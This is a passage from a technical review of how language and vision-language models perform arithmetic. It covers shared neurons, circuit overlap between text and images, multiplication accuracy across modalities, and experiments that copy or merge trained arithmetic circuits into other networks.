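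A model's use of its digit neurons also helped predict whether it would answer correctly. Answers in words were almost always wrong when those neurons contributed little, and more likely, though not certain, to be right when they contributed more. The correlation was modest in a typical model (0.38 in English, where 1 is perfect), but patching confirmed that it reflected the neurons' actual effect.

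This result narrows the claim that arithmetic doesn't depend on format. Naganna and colleagues identified their shared neurons only on problems that the models answered correctly, while de Varda and colleagues included many failures. The two studies are compatible if models tend to succeed when they use the shared neurons and fail when they don't. The output format may also explain some of the lower overlap. Each prompt began with a solved example in the same format, so the models presumably had to write their answers in words, which requires different neurons at the end.

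### Arithmetic and grammar

Shared neurons would be weak evidence of a calculator if the model used the same ones for everything. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) compared circuits for ten tasks in five open models. The tasks included calculating with digits or number words, writing an expression out in words without calculating it, and choosing between "is" and "are" to agree with a subject.

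Their circuits consist of connections between attention heads and whole MLPs. For each task, they kept the 2.5% of connections with the largest estimated effect. They then ran one task with another task's circuit, replacing the activity on all other connections with activity from a problem that has a different answer, and measured the circuit's faithfulness, where 1 would match the full model. These are some of the scores for Qwen3-8B:

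| Circuit taken from | Calculating with digits | Calculating with words | Writing out an expression | Choosing "is" or "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating with digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Calculating with words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Writing out an expression | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Choosing "is" or "are" | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The two calculation circuits are almost interchangeable, and neither works for grammar. But the grammar circuit can do some arithmetic. It scored 0.24, which is 40% of the arithmetic circuit's score. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the grammar circuit scored only 0.02 on arithmetic.

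The circuit for writing out an expression, a task that needs no calculation, scored 0.48 on arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues think that 2.5% of the connections is more than this easy task needs, so the circuit included some unrelated ones. When they kept only as many connections as each task required, transfer to arithmetic weakened.

They also tested whether language and arithmetic share a mechanism for handling structure. One task asked which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first, and another asked for the main word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. The circuit for each task did badly on the other, with scores of 0.14 and 0.18 in Qwen3-8B. The arithmetic circuit scored 0.36 on choosing the first operation, not much more than the grammar circuit's 0.31. The models may therefore evaluate such expressions without first working out the order of operations, perhaps by combining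 simple rules.

The close match between digits and words doesn't necessarily contradict the small overlap that de Varda and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Two formats can use different neurons in the same MLP, which a method that treats each MLP as one component can't detect. The calculations behind the close match were also easier. Qwen3-8B got 77% of them right in English words, compared with the median of 36% in de Varda and colleagues' study. Kisako and colleagues add that two circuits can share few connections and still depend on each other, because a few important connections may serve many tasks.

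### What the shared neurons depend on

Engineers who wanted to extract Llama's calculator could start with the 28 addition neurons. Each neuron has three lists of 4,096 weights, two for reading the model's state and one for writing to it, so all 28 contain about 344,000 of the model's eight billion weights. They would be easy to copy, but the same 4,096 positions in another network's state would hold different information.

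The neurons also need other parts of the model to prepare their input. Mamidanna and colleagues tested a reduced version of Llama-3-8B on plain sums, and Naganna and colleagues point out that it fails on word problems and code. Those formats need more processing before the numbers and the operation reach the last token, even if the same neurons then do the arithmetic. Naganna and colleagues didn't test whether all formats also share the attention heads that deliver the numbers.

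Reuse within text is therefore good evidence that one calculator can serve several kinds of input, provided that something else converts each input to the form the calculator needs. Llama, for example, converts August to an 8 that its addition neurons can use. But it learned the conversion and the addition in the same training run, with each adjusting to the other. Engineers who attach a calculator to a separate network would have to build or train a converter, and none of these experiments shows how hard that would be.

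## Arithmetic on images and speech, and answers in other forms

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, already contain the kind of converter an attached calculator would need. In most of them, a small trained part translates the output of an image network into input for a language model. When such a model receives a picture of "56 + 14", the language model has to add numbers it did not receive as text.

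### How an image enters a language model

The usual design has three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. An adapter converts each list into the form that the language model uses for its own tokens. The language model, or decoder, then processes the converted patches and the words of the question as one sequence:

visual token = adapter(encoder(patch))

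decoder input = visual tokens + text tokens

The adapter can be as simple as one matrix. If the encoder produces 1,000 numbers for each patch and the decoder uses 4,000 for each token, that matrix has 4 million weights, while the decoder may have several billion. The decoder does all the processing after the adapter, so a sum in an image and a typed sum pass through the same attention heads and MLP neurons, though their answers may depend on different ones.

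*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) studied three open models with this design: Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-VL, Mistral's Pixtral-12B and Google's Gemma-3-12B. Qwen's decoder started with the weights of a text-only language model, so it had presumably learned arithmetic before it received any images. Such a decoder also keeps the text model's layout, so engineers can try to merge a mathematics model into it. Google trained Gemma's decoder on both images and text from the start.

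*Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* (2026) supports this account of how visual information enters the model. Its patching experiments identified the "bridge module" as the point where visual information starts to influence the answer. When an image contradicted a written statement, LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image 9.2% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL 80.7% of the time. The same conflict could arise in a calculator behind an adapter if a caption gave one number and the picture another.

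Some evidence also suggests that image and text tokens share part of an internal code. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* takes directions that represent concepts such as "red" in Gemma-2-9B, a text-only model, and adds them to the image tokens of PaliGemma2, a vision-language model. It reports that this improves visual understanding. The result is encouraging for reuse, but a code for quantities may not carry over to images even if a code for colours does.

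### The same calculation, typed and pictured

Nikankin also led the study that described text arithmetic as a bag of heuristics. In the new study, Nikankin and colleagues gave the three models five tasks, each in text and image versions. The tasks were counting objects, arithmetic with two numbers, naming the colour of an object in a given position, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene.

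The arithmetic problems used two-digit numbers, and the pictures showed them in large black type on a white background. The models still did worse on the pictures:

| Model | Arithmetic, typed | Arithmetic, pictured | Counting, typed list | Counting, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-VL | 99.2% | 67.6% | 79.3% | 70.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.0% | 87.5% | 89.3% | 73.4% |
| Pixtral-12B | 25.7% | 22.7% | 49.3% | 66.1% |

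Qwen gets nearly all the typed problems right, so it can evidently do these calculations. Its extra errors on pictures must come from how it reads the numbers or how it passes them on to the calculation. Pixtral is a poor test of this because it gets three quarters of the typed problems wrong and counts more accurately in pictures than in lists.

To find the circuit for each version of a task, the researchers paired every problem with another that has a different answer. They then estimated how much each component matters:

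estimated effect = (activity on the other problem − activity on this one) × slope

The slope is how fast the gap between the two answers' logits changes as the component's activity changes, averaged over five blends of the two inputs. The estimate approximates the effect of patching each component in turn. A component is an attention head or an MLP neuron at one token position. All three models write numbers digit by digit, and the researchers measured effects only on the first digit of the answer. For 56 + 14 = 70, that digit is 7, which depends on the carry from the units.

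They kept the fewest top-ranked components needed for a faithfulness above 80%. For arithmetic, these were 1–6% of all components with typed problems and 3–7% with pictures.

The text and image circuits had few components in common. The researchers measured overlap as Naganna and colleagues did for text formats, but adjusted the result so that random lists would score zero. Averaged over models and tasks, the overlap was 18%, but it depended on the part of the prompt:

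| Part of the prompt | Example | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Data | "56 + 14", typed or pictured | about 0% |
| Query | "What is the result…?" | 12% |
| Last token, where the answer starts | – | 38% |

The 12% is surprising because the words of the query are the same in both versions. If the lists are equally long, an overlap of 38% at the last token would mean that about 55% of the components on each list are also on the other.

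These figures probably understate how much the circuits share, because the measure penalizes any difference in size. If the image circuit contained the whole text circuit but was three times as large, the overlap would be only 33%. Qwen's arithmetic circuit takes 3% of the components for pictures and 1% for text. The researchers expect image circuits to be larger because pictures have more tokens. A model with spare components may also have several circuits that can each do the same task, so even two circuits found from different halves of the typed problems might not match perfectly. Comparing them would give a baseline for judging how low 12% is.

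### Exchanging parts of the circuits

Different sets of components can do the same job, so Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether they could exchange parts of the text and image circuits. For a typed problem, they keep the text circuit's components at the data tokens and the last token, but at the query tokens they keep the components that matter for pictures. They replace all other activity in the model with activity from a different problem. If the model still favours the right answer, the image components can replace the text components at the query tokens.

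The components at the query tokens and the last token could be exchanged between the image and text circuits. Faithfulness stayed close to that of the original circuit, whether image components replaced text components or the reverse. When the researchers exchanged the components at the data tokens, faithfulness fell to the level of randomly chosen components. The models therefore process data differently in images and text, but handle the query and the answer in much the same way for both.

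This fits the earlier evidence on text, where Llama models collect the numbers at the last token and calculate there. If vision-language models do the same, the arithmetic happens in the part that pictures and text can share. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the researchers exchanged lists of components and didn't copy activity from a pictured problem into a typed one with different numbers. Such a test could show whether a pictured 56 reaches the calculation in the same form as a typed 56. The components at the last token may also include many that only select a digit to write, which a model needs however it calculates.

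### Picture information that arrives too late

Since the difference lies in the data tokens, the researchers tracked how these tokens change from layer to layer. They compared the state of each image token with the states of the text tokens in the matching typed prompt, and recorded the closest match. The similarity increased slowly through the layers, and by the time the image tokens resembled text, later tokens had already read from them. If a vision-language model moves its numbers to the last token in the middle layers, as Llama-3-8B does, image tokens that become text-like in layer 30 do so too late to help with the arithmetic.

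Back-patching tests this explanation without changing any weights. The researchers run the model once on a picture and store the states of the image tokens at a late layer. Then they run it again on the same picture and insert the stored states at an earlier layer, so the image tokens resemble text sooner. The run then continues normally. For arithmetic, the best setting copied states from layer 32 to layer 5 in Gemma, and from the layers around 11 to those around 7 in Qwen.

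Accuracy on the image versions rose by 4.6 percentage points on average across all models and tasks, which closed about 32% of the gap to the text versions. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, back-patching raised accuracy by 3.2 points for Qwen, 4.0 for Pixtral and 4.6 for Gemma. The researchers tried many pairs of layers and reported the best for each model and task, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

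Back-patching also gives the image tokens extra processing, which might help by itself. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text versions, whose tokens don't need to become more text-like. The gain was smaller than for images in roughly 79% of cases. This control is weak for arithmetic, because Qwen and Gemma already get 99% of the typed problems right and can hardly improve. Repeating the procedure lowered accuracy in nearly every case, which is better evidence against the extra-processing explanation. The researchers think repetition moves the states too far from those that occurred in training.

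Two thirds of the gap remains. A better adapter might close more of it by delivering text-like tokens from the first layer, but the study didn't train one.

### Marking the objects to count

That study's image prompts put the question after the picture. A decoder processes tokens from left to right, so the question can't affect the image tokens before it. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, put the question first and looked for changes in the image tokens. They studied Qwen 2.5 VL and InternVL3, open models with about seven and eight billion weights.

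When the question is "How many shapes are red?", the tokens of a red heart gain a component that marks the heart as relevant. A probe could tell marked objects from unmarked ones in the middle and later layers. The probe did no better than chance without a question that made some objects relevant.

The researchers then changed the marks. In a picture with one green shape, they added the mark to a blue cross and asked how many shapes were green. The answer should change from 1 to 2, and removing the mark from the green shape should change it to 0. These changes succeeded about 60% of the time, more often than random changes of the same size. The same mark worked on photographs and mostly carried over between counting and two other tasks.

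A count is the simplest arithmetic result, and this study gives the most direct evidence so far of how a vision-language model produces one. The model appears to tag the relevant objects and then work out how many tags there are. But the computer-drawn pictures contained only three objects each and the photographs at most four, so the model could have recognized the number without adding. The study also doesn't trace how the model gets from tags to a number.

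### Multiplication typed, pictured and spoken

In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) tested more recent models on harder problems. They generated 10,000 multiplications and presented each one as text, as an image and, for models that accepted it, as speech. They made separate text and image versions with digits and with number words.

They measured the difficulty of a problem by its load:

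C = total number of digits × number of non-zero digits

Both counts are totals across the two factors. For 47 × 36 the load is 4 × 4 = 16, and for 47 × 60 it is 4 × 3 = 12, because the zero reduces the work. The number of non-zero digit products in long multiplication is at most a quarter of the load, and exactly a quarter when the factors are equally long and contain no zeros. Without zeros, the load is 36 for two three-digit numbers, 64 for two four-digit numbers and 100 for two five-digit numbers. The measure ignores carries, but the researchers found that counting them improves its predictions only slightly.

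For each model and form of input, they fitted a curve to the results:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁C))

β₀ reflects how well the model does on the easiest problems, and β₁ is negative because accuracy falls as the load grows. The curve crosses 50% where C = −β₀/β₁. For GPT-5.4 on typed digits, that is 11.08 / 0.1614, or about 68.6. The table gives the load at which each model's predicted accuracy drops to 50%:

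| Model | Typed digits | Typed words | Pictured digits | Pictured words | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51.3 | 49.7 | 49.8 | 49.6 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.2 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 74.3 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.4 | 52.6 | 52.9 | 52.6 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4o | 53.0 | 52.9 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 53.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6 | 67.9 | 66.9 | 60.6 | – |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.9 | 65.3 | 61.9 | 50.8 | – |

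The speech figure for GPT-4o comes from a separate audio version of the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't in the table because it made no errors up to a load of 100 with any form of input. In an extended test with loads up to 400, it began to fail at around 360, which is the load of 1632178320 × 5683473970.

The first four models in the table multiply about equally well whether the numbers are given as text or as an image, and the two models tested with speech did as well with it as with text. Only GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 have real trouble with some images, mainly images of number words. For two three-digit numbers without zeros, Grok's curves give an accuracy of 98% when the numbers are typed as digits and 79% when they are shown as images of words.

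The threshold is only one point on each curve, so ranking models by it can mislead. Qwen3-VL-235B has a higher threshold than GPT-5.4, but on typed digits GPT-5.4 is more accurate up to a load of about 61. On two three-digit numbers, GPT-5.4 scores 99.5% and Qwen scores 97.4%.

### Reading the numbers or multiplying them

Balter and colleagues also tested whether the models could perceive the numbers in each form. They report accuracy above 99% across modalities, even where multiplication had largely failed, and conclude that the main limit is computation rather than perception. For most of the models, the table alone supports this conclusion, because they fail at the same load on typed and pictured problems.

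The conclusion is less certain for Grok 4.20. The paper summarizes the perception result without giving a figure for each model, so Grok's trouble with words shown in images could still come partly from misreading them. A model could also fail between reading and calculating. It may name the digits correctly when asked, yet not have them in a usable form when it has to multiply immediately. Nikankin and colleagues found something similar in older models, whose image tokens became text-like only in later layers.

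Two differences may explain why Qwen2-7B-VL lost a third of its accuracy on pictures of two-digit problems, while Qwen3-VL-30B loses almost none on larger ones. The newer model may have a better encoder and adapter. The models in the multiplication test were also allowed to write out their working, whereas the older models had to answer with a single number. A model that starts by copying "47 × 36" from the picture into its answer has turned the image problem into a text problem, and can then calculate with text tokens as usual.

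Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly relied on writing. It produced at least ten times as many tokens as the other models and took over an hour for each form of input, while the others took minutes. Its score therefore reflects a long written procedure much more than a calculator in its layers. The other models may have written little. In the study by Baherwani and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of four-digit products right with no written working, while GPT-5.4's curve gives only 68% for typed four-digit factors without zeros. A test that forbids written working and compares typed with pictured products in the same model would separate the two explanations.

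Balter and colleagues describe a simple model of errors in which each digit operation fails independently with the same probability, so accuracy shrinks by a constant factor with every extra operation. If the number of operations grows in proportion to the load, a model that gets half its answers right at a load of 53 should get about 63% right at 36 and 27% at 100. The fitted curve for Gemini 2.5 Flash gives 90% at 36 and 0.3% at 100, which is better than this predicts on small problems and far worse on large ones. Barman and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that a model has not learned a general rule, and it appears with pictures and speech as much as with text.

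### Making a model use one method

Balter and colleagues also tested which of three multiplication methods the two Qwen models tend to use: column multiplication, splitting one factor (47 × 36 = 40 × 36 + 7 × 36), or rounding with a correction (49 × 51 = 50² − 1). For each problem, they supplied the opening words of a solution in each style and measured how well each model predicted them. On average, both models predicted the splitting openings best, whether the problem was given as text or as an image.

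This is weak evidence about how the models calculate, because a familiar phrase needn't match the computation behind it. The researchers designed each problem to favour one of the three methods, and the model's preferred wording matched that method only 29–34% of the time, about what guessing would give.

A second test compared correct and incorrect intermediate steps with the same wording. The correct step was almost always less surprising to both models, with images as well as text. In the larger Qwen, however, the average difference in surprise between correct and incorrect steps fell from 0.88 for text to 0.28 for images.

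The researchers then tried to make the models use one method. They trained small sets of extra weights, known as LoRA adapters, on about 1,000 worked solutions in a single style. (These have nothing to do with the adapter that converts images.) With three methods and 144 test problems, there were 432 comparisons for each model:

| Model | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
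|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 1 | 113 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 4 | 117 |

Balter and colleagues infer that the models contain a well-tuned router, which picks a suitable method for each problem and works better than any single method, but their own control undermines this. They trained another set of extra weights on the general format of worked solutions, without the steps of any particular method, and it also turned right answers into wrong ones far more often than the reverse. The training itself seems to have disrupted the models' arithmetic, whatever method it taught. Fine-tuning a model on a few neat worked examples to improve its calculator is likely to carry the same risk.

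The extra weights for different methods changed the models in different directions. In the smaller Qwen, the average similarity between two methods was 0.11, where 1 means the same direction. Training the same method twice from different random starts gave 0.26. The methods can therefore be told apart by their weights, but even the same method didn't produce a very similar change each time.

### Networks that draw the answer

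All these models produce text. Hoshen and Peleg (2015), in *Visual Learning of Arithmetic Operations*, trained small networks to answer with a picture. The network received two images of 15 × 60 pixels, each showing a number of up to seven digits, and had to draw the sum of the two numbers in a third image. It had three hidden layers of 256 units each. It trained on 150,000 examples, and its only feedback was the error in each pixel's brightness, with nothing to indicate that the images showed numbers.

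The researchers used text-recognition software to read the drawings for 30,000 new problems. For addition, 1.9% of the digits were wrong. If errors fall independently on seven digits, about 87% of the sums were entirely right. They then removed the visual part of the task by giving a smaller network the digits directly, each as a row of ten switches with one turned on:

| Operation | Wrong digits, with pictures | Wrong digits, without pictures |
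|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Subtraction | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Multiplication | 71.5% | 37.6% |
| Addition in Roman numerals | 74.3% | 0.7% |

For ordinary addition, reading and drawing the digits add almost no difficulty, and the weights show why. Each unit in the first hidden layer responds to a certain digit in a certain place, such as a 2 at the far left, and each unit in the last hidden layer draws one digit in one place. The middle of the network turns the input digits into the digits of the answer. The network thus developed separate parts for reading, calculating and drawing, although its training did not require this.

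The calculator in the middle could also work with uncertain input. When the researchers added heavy noise to the pictures, one digit could be read as either 5 or 8. The network drew a blurred mixture of 8 and 1, the answer digits that those two readings would give. A text model can't write such an answer because it has to choose a single token at each step.

The network failed at multiplication with pictures even after the researchers added two more hidden layers. It drew the first two digits and the last digit of the answer correctly but left the four in the middle blurred. Ten years later, the small transformer of Bai and colleagues failed to learn much the same digits with ordinary training. The earlier network also did badly when it received the digits directly, so the difficulty has little to do with pictures.

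Roman numerals are the more useful case for connecting a calculator to images. With large numbers, the longest numeral had 35 symbols, some of which the researchers had invented. A network learned to add such numerals almost perfectly when it received the symbols directly, and the symbols are not hard to recognize. But the network failed when it was trained on the whole task, from picture to picture. Hoshen and Peleg attribute the failure to the difficulty of learning to read and add at the same time, and suggest teaching the network to read first. In this case the parts would need to be trained separately, which is an argument for building such systems from modules.

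These networks depend heavily on their set-up and are a long way from reading a photographed receipt. The numbers always had the same font and position. Shuffling the pixels of every picture in the same way would make no difference to the network, though a person could no longer read the picture.

There is little evidence about current models that answer in pictures or speech. Balter and colleagues varied only the input, and Nikankin and colleagues required a one-word answer. The nearest recent result is that Llama-3.1-8B can turn the sum 14 into "February", which changes what the output means, but the output is still text. Some voice assistants write the answer as text and pass it to a separate speech program, so the arithmetic is finished before the speech begins. For models that produce sound or pixels directly, without that intermediate text, the only direct evidence in these studies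 comes from Hoshen and Peleg's 2015 networks.

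## Copying trained parts into another network

An engineer can copy a trained adder's weights into another network in seconds, but the copy is useless if the two networks encode information differently. For example, the adder might represent the digit 7 with the same pattern of values that the receiving network uses for a comma. The copied weights would then process every comma as a 7, and later layers would decode the result incorrectly.

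Further training can fix this by letting the other layers learn to work with the new part. But training changes weights only to reduce error on the current examples, so if few of them involve arithmetic, it may overwrite the adder.

### Arithmetic that overwrites grammar

Sharma, Muralidhar and Ramakrishnan (2022), in *Overcoming Barriers to Skill Injection in Language Modeling*, measured overwriting in the opposite direction. They took DistilBERT, a small language model that had already learned from ordinary text, and trained it on about 22,000 additions and subtractions. Then they fine-tuned it on standard language tasks and compared its scores with those of a DistilBERT that had never had the arithmetic training:

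| Language task | No arithmetic training | Arithmetic training | Arithmetic training with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Recognizing paraphrases | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Judging whether a review is positive | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

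A network that gives the same answer for every sentence scores 0 on the grammar task. The second task has three possible answers, so 0.36 is close to guessing. Both scores were measured after fine-tuning on the task itself, so the arithmetic training had done damage that a normal amount of fine-tuning didn't repair.

The last column shows the effect of elastic weight consolidation, a method that makes it costly to change weights that mattered for the network's earlier work:

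loss = arithmetic loss + sum over all weights of (λ/2) × F × (new value − old value)²

F measures how strongly the network's original predictions depend on a weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weights with a small F can change freely. The penalty restored most of the language scores without making the arithmetic worse.

The same penalty might protect a copied calculator while the network around it learns something else, but Sharma and colleagues didn't test that. They measured how far their network's answers were from the right ones, and the error never reached zero.

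### An adder inside a larger network

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) ran the most direct test of copying a calculator in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, the first version of their study of addition and subtraction. They wanted to reuse only "known-good" addition networks, meaning networks whose procedure they understood, whose edge cases they had all identified and tested, and which made at most one error in a million sums.

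They copied such a network, with two layers and three attention heads per layer, into the same positions in an untrained network. They built seven networks this way, six with a third layer and some with a fourth head in each layer. They then trained every weight, including the copied ones, on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition.

An untrained network has no internal code of its own, so the other layers could learn to use the adder's code from the start. This makes the experiment much easier than adding a calculator to a finished language model.

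In one six-digit network, 98 components, counted separately at each token position, affected the answers. Of these, 48 had come from the adder. After training, 39 of the 48 helped with at least two of three kinds of question: additions, subtractions with a positive answer and subtractions with a negative answer.

The new tasks were similar to the old ones. A component that had computed the last digit of a column's sum now also computed the difference between the two digits. For 7 and 3, it would output both 0, the last digit of the sum, and 4, the difference. Some components that had computed carries now also computed borrows. Quirke and colleagues suspected that such components output several results at once and that other components select the right one, using the operator and the sign of the answer. They later found no single switch for this selection, which involves many directions in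 the network's state.

All seven networks got at least 99.999% of both additions and subtractions right, and one reached 99.9999% on both. These figures don't show that copying helped, because networks that start from random weights can also learn both operations and share components between them. The later version of the study has enough results for a comparison. These are the errors per million questions in networks with three layers:

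| Digits | Addition, random start | Addition, copied adder | Subtraction, random start | Subtraction, copied adder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 50 | 7 | 1,196 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 33 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 6 | 295 | 7 |
| 11 | 0 | 11,066 | 13 | 1,120 |

Networks with the copied adder made fewer subtraction errors for nine and ten digits, but far more for eight and eleven. Each figure comes from a single network, and most pairs also differ in their random seed, training length or number of heads. The table therefore doesn't show that copying the adder consistently helps or hurts.

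The study's 11-digit addition network made only two errors per million by itself, but the network that started from a copied adder got more than 1% of additions wrong, even though a fifth of its training examples were still additions. Longer training might have repaired this overwriting, but engineers can't assume that a calculator still works after the network around it has learned something new.

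One precaution is to keep the copied weights fixed. Quirke and colleagues approximated this by copying the original weights back in every 100 training steps. When they restored only the useful attention heads, a six-digit network made 3 addition errors and 8 subtraction errors per million. When they also restored the useful MLPs, it made 17 addition errors and 3,120 subtraction errors per million.

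This result may understate how well fixed weights can work. Between resets, the copied weights drifted and the other layers adapted to the drifted version, which the next reset erased. If the copied weights had never changed, the other layers could have adapted to a stable version. But the result also fits the evidence on reuse. If subtraction needs the adder's components to serve a second function, fixing their weights will make subtraction harder to learn.

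What is known about the original adder no longer applies once its weights change. Quirke and colleagues don't call the combined networks known-good, because they don't fully understand how those networks subtract. Copying the adder helped them predict where the components for each step were likely to be, but they had to test those components again.

### When the network ignores the new part

A network with a copied calculator can also learn to answer without using it. Somani (2026) ran into this problem in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* while trying to prove claims about a circuit mathematically. The task was to choose a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation, not to do arithmetic, but the experiment placed a finished part inside a trained network the size of the small GPT-2.

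The new parts were two short programs that replaced two of the network's 144 attention heads. Each program used fixed rules about tokens and their positions to determine where to read from. Somani then retrained the whole network until it gave the right mark for all 1,280 prompts. But removing both programs didn't change any of these outputs.

The original network had a backup for the two attention heads, since it still got 1,256 of the 1,280 choices right without them. Retraining had extended the backup to the remaining 24 prompts instead of making the network depend on the programs. The same problem appeared in a network with only about 8,000 weights.

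A language model that receives a calculator would be at similar risk, because it can already do many calculations. Training could improve its existing arithmetic and leave the calculator unused, and only ablation would reveal this.

Somani solved part of the problem by freezing every weight outside the programs and training only the weights that carry information through them. Removing the programs after this training leaves exactly the same network as removing them before it, so the training can't have created a new bypass or strengthened the old backup, which is still there.

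One of the programs turned out to be unnecessary. The final circuit runs from the input through the first MLP and the other program to the output. A solver, which is software that either proves a mathematical statement or finds a counterexample, confirmed four claims about it for all 1,280 prompts:

- The circuit chooses the right mark.
- Changing irrelevant text in the prompt doesn't change the choice.
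- Every connection is necessary for at least one prompt.
- No change of up to 0.01 in each value of the final state can change the choice.

A simple formula gives the largest safe change for each prompt:

largest safe change = lead of the right mark's logit / total difference between the two marks' output weights

If the right mark leads by 3 and the two sets of output weights differ by a total of 150, every value in the final state can change by just under 0.02 without reversing the choice. The smallest such change allowed for any of the prompts was 0.015. To make such proofs possible, Somani had also replaced or removed parts of the standard transformer that are hard to express in exact arithmetic.

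The proofs are much stronger than the evidence for the adders, which Quirke and colleagues call "verified" because they passed experiments and a test of a million random sums. However, the proofs apply only to the rebuilt circuit and the 1,280 listed prompts, and the solver found a counterexample outside that list. Running all the listed prompts would have been enough to prove the claim that the circuit chooses the right mark. The solver is more useful for the last claim, because nobody can list every possible small change.

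Before building this circuit, Somani tried to find an exact one already in the network. For the similar task of choosing a closing bracket, the first circuit got every prompt used to find it right, but only 247 of 256 new ones. The second got 255 of 256. The third got all 512 new prompts right, but only by including all 144 attention heads. An engineer trying to cut a calculator out of a language model could face the same choice between a small part that occasionally fails and one that includes most of the model.

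### Weights from tasks with no arithmetic

A copied part may help a network learn arithmetic even if the part has never processed a sum. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on rule-based sequences of symbols. They used tasks that involve no arithmetic, such as closing brackets in the right order, repeating a list, removing duplicates from a list, and predicting a cellular automaton, which is a row of zeros and ones that changes according to a fixed rule.

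The researchers copied the trained weights into new networks and trained those on other tasks, including addition, multiplication and looking up a value in a list. All the weights could change during this second stage. The table gives the percentage of the answer's tokens that were right when the researchers copied the whole network:

| First task | Addition | Addition, digits reversed | Multiplication | Looking up a value |
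|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 59 | 76 | 43 | 11 |
| Brackets, 4 kinds | 53 | 36 | 47 | 98 |
| Brackets, 16 kinds | 88 | 84 | 39 | 97 |
| Repeating a list | 55 | 43 | 47 | 19 |
| Removing duplicates | 53 | 45 | 44 | 19 |
| Cellular automaton | 70 | 91 | – | 11 |

The result depends heavily on the first task. Training first on sixteen kinds of brackets raised accuracy on addition by 29 points, but training first on four kinds lowered it by 6. The researchers can't explain which first tasks help with which later ones.

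The best result for multiplication, averaged over three runs, was 4 points above the random start. Scores typically varied by about 5 points between runs, so this gain could easily be due to chance. Shinnick and colleagues also report that this kind of training did better than training on web text.

None of these networks is a reliable calculator. The scores are per digit, and a network that gets 88% of digits right would get fewer than half of six-digit answers completely right if its errors were independent.

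Copying only the attention layers sometimes worked better than copying the whole network. When the original network had been trained to repeat a list, copying all of it gave 19% on looking up a value, while copying only the attention layers gave 99%. When it had been trained to remove duplicates, copying all of it gave 53% on addition, while copying only the attention layers gave 81%. The MLPs had apparently learned something specific to the first task that interfered with the second.

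But the best result for addition came from copying the whole network trained on sixteen kinds of brackets. Copying only its attention layers gave 59%, and copying only its MLPs gave 60%, no better than random weights. The useful structure may need both kinds of layer, or it may be in the codes for tokens and positions, which the researchers copied only with the whole network.

They also combined the attention layers from the network that removed duplicates with the MLPs from the cellular automaton network:

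| Copied parts | Addition | Addition, digits reversed | Looking up a value | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 59 | 76 | 11 | 83 |
| Attention from removing duplicates | 81 | 54 | 89 | 98 |
| MLPs from the cellular automaton | 63 | 71 | 9 | 77 |
| Both | 80 | 83 | 94 | 99 |

The combined network did reasonably well on all four tasks, which neither set of layers did alone. On ordinary addition, however, it did no better than the attention layers alone. On reversed addition, it beat random weights by 7 points, but scores varied by around 20 points between runs.

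Shinnick and colleagues tested whether copied weights help because of their arrangement or only because their sizes suit further training. They shuffled the weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Accuracy on addition fell from 88% to 61%, so nearly all the benefit depended on the arrangement. For sorting, much of the benefit remained after shuffling.

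These experiments show that the weights from one task can be a good starting point for another. Every weight kept changing after the copying, so the experiments don't show that a trained part can work in a new network without further training.

A follow-up, *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025), applies the idea to vision transformers, which process the patches of a picture as tokens. Before the network receives any pictures, it trains on strings of symbols generated by formal grammars. Each string has as many symbols as a picture has patches, and the network has to fill in the hidden ones. This training is meant to teach the network general ways of processing sequences that it can also use for images. The weights learned from symbols are carried over to pictures, but the symbols don't represent numbers.

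### Averaging a mathematics model with a vision model

Engineers can also combine two finished models by averaging their weights. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bring Reason to Vision*, did this with vision-language models and language models that other groups had fine-tuned on mathematics. They left the image encoder and adapter alone and changed only the language model behind them:

merged = base + λ × (vision − base) + (1 − λ) × (mathematics − base)

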